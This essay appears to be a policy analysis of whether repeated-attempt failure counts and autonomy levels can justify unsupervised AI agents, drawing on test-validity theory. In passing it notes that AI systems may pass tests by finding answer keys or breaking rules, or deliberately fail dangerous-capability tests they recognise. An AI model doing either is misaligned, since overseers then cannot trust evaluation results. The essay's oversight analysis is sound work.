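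For a decision about danger, k should be the number of attempts an attacker can make before anyone notices. The evaluator needs far more runs than that. If a system fails all 100 test runs, its success rate could still be about 3% per attempt, which would give an attacker with 100 attempts a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with 95% confidence that pass@100 is below 5%, an evaluator would need about 5,840 runs without a success. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* adds that pass@k describes only the current model and puts no upper bound on what it could do after more training. A low pass@k is therefore weak reassurance if anyone can download and retrain the model.

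A decision about supervision needs evidence of more than consistency, because a system can make the same mistake every time. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning from patient records, separates cases where every attempt is right from those where every attempt agrees on a wrong verdict. The decision also needs a separate limit on severity, because a score that combines frequency and severity can be the same for two agents that a bank would not regard as equally safe. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score by multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of the violations, and subtracting the result from one. An agent that commits the gravest kind of violation on 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a minor one on 4%.

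### How current policy describes autonomy

Developers' safety frameworks have mostly described autonomy by what a model could accomplish. In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set one threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set one at a model as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Both thresholds address the risk that a model that can do AI research might speed up the development of more powerful models.

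*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) recommends measuring how autonomously AI agents do AI research, using six automation levels, AL0 to AL5, for each kind of task. Anthropic has published figures of this type, reporting that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development and at least collaborates on more than 90%, but isn't fully autonomous in any part the company measured. California's Government Operations Agency has recommended requiring similar reports. These levels record how people and AI divide the work, which is much closer to autonomy than a failure count is. But they describe what a company has chosen to delegate, so they can't show whether the choice was wise.

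In *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues note that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. An annex to the Act lists a model's level of autonomy among the factors to consider but gives no scale for it. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models asks companies to define their own measurable tiers of systemic risk. A company could propose a tier based on failure counts, but the code doesn't supply one.

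In the United States, six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, under a voluntary accord signed in September. These commitments concern how companies check their work and don't set a level of autonomy. Reuters reported in December that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The most detailed scheme is a proposal for banks and other financial firms. US banking agencies left AI agents out of their April 2026 guidance on model risk. To fill that gap, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes five tiers of autonomy, T0 to T4, defined by what an agent does and who takes over when it can't continue. At T2, a person approves every material action. At T4, nobody approves actions as they happen, and the system must fall back to a tested safe state when something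 goes wrong.

The tier depends on what people actually do. If the logs show that reviewers approve everything by reflex, an agent that is officially at T2 counts as T3. Hsu and colleagues also propose reliability floors, which an agent either passes or fails. Their example floors for a coding agent include no attempted catastrophic action during testing and no unrecoverable tool failure. An agent that fails a safety floor doesn't get a profile, however good its average performance. They recommend repeated runs but decline to combine the results into one score.

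None of these thresholds, tiers or levels depends on the mean or variance of a failure count. According to *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deploying AI agents, an organisation needs evidence that the system can do the work, permission under law, contract and policy, and a responsible person who accepts the remaining risk. Meeting one condition doesn't establish the others. A failure count could contribute only to the first, so a rule that granted permission on that basis would skip the other two.

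### From a score to a decision

Specialists in educational testing have long asked when a score justifies a decision. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association publishes with two other organisations, ties validity to a particular interpretation and use of the scores, so anyone who calls a test valid must say what it is valid for.

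The psychometrician Michael Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, proposes setting out the whole argument from test responses to the claims people make from them, and then judging whether each step is plausible. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, a guide for medical educators, explain the four steps in Kane's scheme. Applied to a failure count, they look like this:

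| Step | What it assumes | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | the verifier marked each attempt correctly | it accepted wrong answers or rejected right ones |
| Generalisation | the count would be similar on other tasks of the same kind | a few very hard tasks decided the result |
| Extrapolation | the system will do as well in real work | nobody resets the database after a mistake |
| Decision | doing this well is a good reason to remove the supervisor | rare failures are too costly |

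*Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* moves almost directly from generalisation to a decision about supervision, concluding that systems at the Autonomous Level may not need it.

The decision step requires more than a good prediction. The *Standards* give the example of a school district that keeps children out of kindergarten if they score badly on a readiness test. Even if the test predicts who will do well, low scorers might gain more from starting school than from waiting, so the district needs evidence that the delay benefits them. Similarly, a regulator who required supervision only below the Autonomous Level would need evidence that supervision prevents more harm there than above it. If systems above the level fail rarely but disastrously, supervising them might prevent the most harm.

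Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects to using "validity" to describe both what a score means and whether people should use it. A failure count might be an excellent measure of how efficiently a system searches for answers and still be a poor basis for removing its supervisor. A regulator needs to settle both what the count measures and whether it justifies that decision.

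Salaudeen and colleagues argue that the evidence required grows with the gap between the measurement and the claim. It takes little evidence to show that a system solved a set of programming problems in few attempts, more to show that it will do the same on a company's own code, and far more to show that the company can let it work unsupervised. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a version of the framework for policymakers, therefore starts by identifying the exact claim.

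The *Standards* describe five kinds of evidence, which concern a test's content, the processes behind the responses, its internal structure, its relations to other variables, and the consequences of using it.

### Whether the tasks represent the work

A test used to decide how closely to supervise a system would have to use tasks that resemble the work the system will do alone. These should include flawed requests it should refuse, situations where it should ask questions, and actions that could do damage. A test of how dangerous the system is should instead include many of the most harmful attacks, even if they are uncommon.

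Most benchmarks fall short of this. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their tasks. *Measuring what Matters* illustrates the problem with a mathematics exam taken without calculators, which uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's results on such an exam wouldn't predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

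The Survival Game's experiments resemble unsupervised work less than most agent benchmarks do, because the systems ranked possible answers and took no actions. Newer tests cover parts of unsupervised work, such as updating business records or knowing when to stop. But the autonomy level also depends on how many nearly impossible tasks the designers include, so a regulator would need a fixed rule for choosing tasks. A random sample of the requests a company receives would be a good start, although the level would then apply only to that company.

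### Whether attempts fail for the supposed reasons

The Survival Game attributes long runs of failure to searching outwards from memorised answers. To support this, researchers would have to examine individual attempts and rule out other causes, such as ambiguous instructions, faulty tools and wrong answer keys. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, for example, made the computer-use agents they tested more reliable just by clarifying the instructions.

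Researchers need to examine successes too, because a system might pass by finding the answer key or breaking a rule. A system that recognises a test for dangerous capabilities might also fail it on purpose. One open problem that Hsu and colleagues list is how to keep benchmarks trustworthy when agents recognise them.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) gives a rubric for judging studies of AI systems that escape human control. To get the best rating on construct validity, a study must define its concept precisely, distinguish it from neighbouring concepts, and address alternative explanations such as memorisation. The Survival Game defines its levels precisely, but it doesn't separate autonomy from skill at prediction, or test whether the sandpile theory explains the failures better than simpler accounts do.

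Outsiders could check many of these points if developers published the result of every attempt. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for this in AI evaluation generally. The case is especially strong for failure counts, because a single faulty question can make the mean infinite, and individual results would reveal it.

### Whether the thresholds are stable

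Real systems may behave much the same just above and just below the boundaries at decay rates of 2 and 3. Suppose that two systems fail at least once on every task, that their failure counts follow power laws with decay rates of 2.9 and 3.1, and that neither fails more than 10,000 times on any task. On average, they fail 1.43 and 1.32 times per task, with standard deviations of 3.3 and 2.0. The second system is somewhat better, but the difference hardly seems to justify supervising only the first.

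*Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* describes its method as mathematically well defined and free of hyperparameters, the settings that a researcher must choose. This is true of the definition, but anyone running an actual test must choose the tasks, the verifier, the model's temperature and the range of failure counts used to fit the power law. A regulator would want to know how often reasonable changes to these choices alter a system's level.

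*Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, tests whether its ranking of models by pass^3 depends on the score a run needs to pass. That score is normally 0.75, and the researchers tried six other cut-offs. They compared the rankings using the Kendall correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. The correlation with the original ranking was 0.89 at a cut-off of 0.70, 0.93 at 0.80 and 0.74 at 0.90. Without ties, a correlation of 0.74 means that about 13% of pairs of models change places. That is tolerable for a league table, but a legal threshold needs a firmer basis, because a company could lose its permission if the cut-off changed.

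Repeating the test may also give a different result. If the tail follows a power law exactly, the standard error of the estimated decay rate is about (α − 1)/√n, where α is the decay rate and n is the number of tasks in the tail. For a system with a true decay rate of 3.1 and 110 tasks in the tail, the standard error is 0.2. The estimate will fall below 3 about 31% of the time, and two independent tests will put the system on the same side of 3 only 57% of the time. If one task in 20 reaches the tail, even this level of agreement requires 2,200 tasks per test.

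Conditions that several runs share can also distort the result. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that such conditions can only raise pass^k above the value expected from independent runs with the same average success rate. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on days when a server works normally and 50% on days when the server is overloaded, and both kinds of day are equally common. Three runs will all succeed 34.3% of the time if they take place on separate days, but 42.7% of the time if they take place on the same day. A testing rule should therefore specify when the runs take place, and the timing should preferably match how people will use the agent.

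Good repeatability alone wouldn't make the level valid. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a benchmark can repeatedly give the same score while leaving out much of what it is supposed to cover.

### Whether the level predicts anything outside the test

This evidence matters most for policy, because a regulator cares about what happens after the test. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), which applies the theory to agent evaluations, examines whether a score correlates with an outside criterion and related measures, but not with unrelated ones.

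Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks to check how the benchmarks relate to each other. Two reasoning benchmarks often ranked the models no more similarly than a reasoning and a knowledge benchmark did, though they should if "reasoning" and "knowledge" refer to separate abilities. Benchmarks with the same format sometimes produced more similar rankings than benchmarks for the same concept. Model rankings on BBQ-accuracy, a common test of social bias, were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests.

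Some disagreement may be legitimate, since two tests can measure different parts of a term as broad as "safety". Still, the results are a good reason not to trust a level's name.

Researchers could test the Autonomous Level in the same way, by ranking systems on their failure counts in office tasks, the amount of human help they needed with those tasks, and their failure counts on unrelated puzzles. If the office failure counts measure autonomy, their ranking should match the human-help ranking more closely than the puzzle ranking. If it matches the puzzle ranking more closely, the counts probably measure general ability or something about the counting method.

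No published study appears to have assigned Survival Game levels to systems and then recorded how much supervision they needed. Other measures give reason for caution, since disengagement counts made Cruise's cars look far more independent than they were, and time horizons estimated from benchmarks were much longer than those for companies' internal work. Measures other than failure counts often lack validation too. In Bean and colleagues' review, just over half of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Hsu and colleagues also leave open which of their own measures best predict real incidents.

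### What people would do with the level

A test can be accurate and still do harm when people act on it. Cook and Hatala give the example of the blood test for prostate-specific antigen. High levels are strongly associated with prostate cancer, but doctors no longer widely recommend the test for screening because it leads to unnecessary biopsies and to treatment that often doesn't help. A label such as "Autonomous" could do similar harm if buyers take it as permission to stop checking.

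A threshold also gives developers a reason to improve the score without improving the system. Salaudeen and colleagues compare this to teaching to the test. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that lists misaligned incentives and gaming among nine systemic problems with AI benchmarks.

The Autonomous Level is unusually easy to game. Suppose System G's tasks are multiple-choice questions with four options, and it always gives the same wrong answers to the 1% it fails. If its developer then makes it guess at random on one attempt in ten, it has at least a 2.5% chance of success on every question, which makes the mean and variance of its failure count finite. The system moves from the Limited Level to the Autonomous Level, although its accuracy falls from 99% to about 92%.

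Other tricks, such as leaving out the hardest tasks, loosening the verifier or training on the test questions, would work on most repeated-attempt measures. Hsu and colleagues suggest that independent assessors use a hidden set of scenarios that changes over time. This would make it harder to train on the answers, but it wouldn't stop the random guessing, which exploits the definition of the level. A regulator could prevent the guessing by also setting a minimum accuracy or pass^k, but the policy would then rely mostly on that minimum rather than on the level.

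When the threshold concerns danger, developers have an incentive to make a model look harmless. They could do this by allowing it too few attempts, giving it poor tools, or testing a version that refuses dangerous requests even though users could easily remove the refusals. Someone without a stake in the result should therefore choose the number of attempts and the tools.

### A study that could settle the question

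The decisive test would assign levels to many systems, put them to work under supervision, and check whether the levels predict what the supervisors have to do. Suppose researchers recruit 60 deployments, each with its own model, harness, tools and job. Before work begins, a separate team tests each system repeatedly on a random sample of past tasks. The team records single-shot accuracy, pass^k, false claims of success and failure counts, then assigns levels by a rule published in advance.

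Each system then handles a random sample of new tasks while a human supervisor watches. The supervisors don't know the systems' levels, because they might otherwise watch the "Autonomous" systems less closely. Whenever a supervisor steps in, independent reviewers replay the case on a copy of the records to decide whether the intervention was necessary. The reviewers also look for harm that the supervisor missed, and record how serious it was and whether anyone could undo it.

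The supervisors need testing too, because a system with an inattentive supervisor would seem to need little help. Hsu and colleagues describe inserting wrong but harmless proposals into a reviewer's queue, measuring how many the reviewer catches, and blocking them all before they take effect.

The researchers would then predict the number of necessary interventions and the amount of harm in deployments they had set aside. They would make one forecast from accuracy alone and another from accuracy and the level. Using the level in policy would be justified if it clearly improved the forecast, particularly among systems with similar accuracy. It should also predict better than pass^k and the rate of false success claims, which are easier to estimate. Afterwards, the researchers could remove supervision from a random selection of reversible, low-risk tasks to see whether removing it makes less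 difference for systems at the higher level.

The study might fail at the first stage because all the systems are at the same level. In Li and colleagues' business tests, every model had tasks it never completed, so none had shown a finite mean failure count. If every system is at the Limited Level, or the evaluators can't tell whether it is, the level can't predict which systems need more supervision.

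Another limitation is that serious harm is rare. If each of the 60 systems handled 2,000 tasks and one task in 100,000 led to a disaster, the researchers would expect about one disaster in the whole study. They could learn a good deal about routine interventions but very little about the worst outcomes, so for those they would have to rely on near misses, deliberately difficult scenarios and limits on what the systems can do.

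### The cost of a wrong level

Even a level that predicted fairly well might be too inaccurate to use. Suppose that 10 systems in 100 are fit to work unsupervised, and that a test passes 90% of the fit ones and 10% of the others. It will pass nine fit systems and nine unfit ones, so a system that passes has only a 50% chance of being fit.

Whether that's acceptable depends on the costs. If supervision costs $100,000 a year and prevents $1 million of damage from an unfit system, an owner should remove supervision only when the chance that the system is unfit is below 10%. To meet that standard while still passing nine fit systems, the test could pass at most one of the 90 unfit ones, an error rate of about 1.1% instead of 10%.

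Mistakes have different consequences when the decision is about danger. Extra safeguards for a harmless model might delay its release by a few weeks, while a missed danger could lead to an attack on a hospital. A regulator would reasonably accept many false alarms to avoid one such miss. A threshold strict enough for granting unsupervised access would let few systems pass, so using the same threshold to detect danger would miss too many dangerous systems.

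### If policy cannot wait

A reasonable objection is that nobody can postpone these decisions until such a study is finished. Companies are already deploying agents, and a regulator who refuses to use imperfect tests leaves the choice to the developers, who use imperfect tests themselves. Developers also release new models every few months, so most of the systems in a year-long study would be out of date when it ended. (The study would still be useful, since its purpose is to validate the measure. But researchers would have to check that the relation between scores and outcomes holds for newer systems.)

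Policymakers can sensibly use repeated-attempt results now, but only for decisions that would do limited harm if the results were misleading. Validity theory allows for this. The *Standards* don't require all five kinds of evidence for every use, and Cook and Hatala want more evidence when a wrong decision would do more harm. Salaudeen and colleagues stress that a test too weak for a broad claim can still support a narrow one.

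One such use is as an alarm. If a system carries out a dangerous attack even once in many attempts, that is direct evidence that it can, and a regulator can require safeguards without knowing anything about the tail of the distribution. But a regulator shouldn't clear a system just because no attempt succeeded, for the same reasons that a low pass@k is hard to establish.

Repeated runs can also justify keeping a supervisor. An agent that deletes the wrong records in three runs out of 100 isn't ready to manage them alone. Completing all 100 runs without damage would justify a supervised trial, preferably on work that people can undo. The Survival Game's level adds nothing to either judgement. An interim rule would do better to state the number of tasks and attempts, what went wrong and who checked the results.

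*Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, shows how permission could then grow in small steps. An agent begins by suggesting code that a person applies, and at the highest of five levels it merges and deploys code within set policies. It gains each level for one class of task at a time by meeting set evidence requirements, and automatically loses the level if new tests or results from real use cross a threshold. It would therefore lose some of its permission if a model upgrade made it perform worse.

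The specific requirements in *Soei* still need validation, but its provision for revoking permission reduces the damage from a mistaken threshold. Hsu and colleagues provide similar protection with an expiry date. In their coding example, the agent may write and test code and propose changes, but a person must approve every merge. That profile lapses after a month, or sooner if the model, its tools or its controls change materially.
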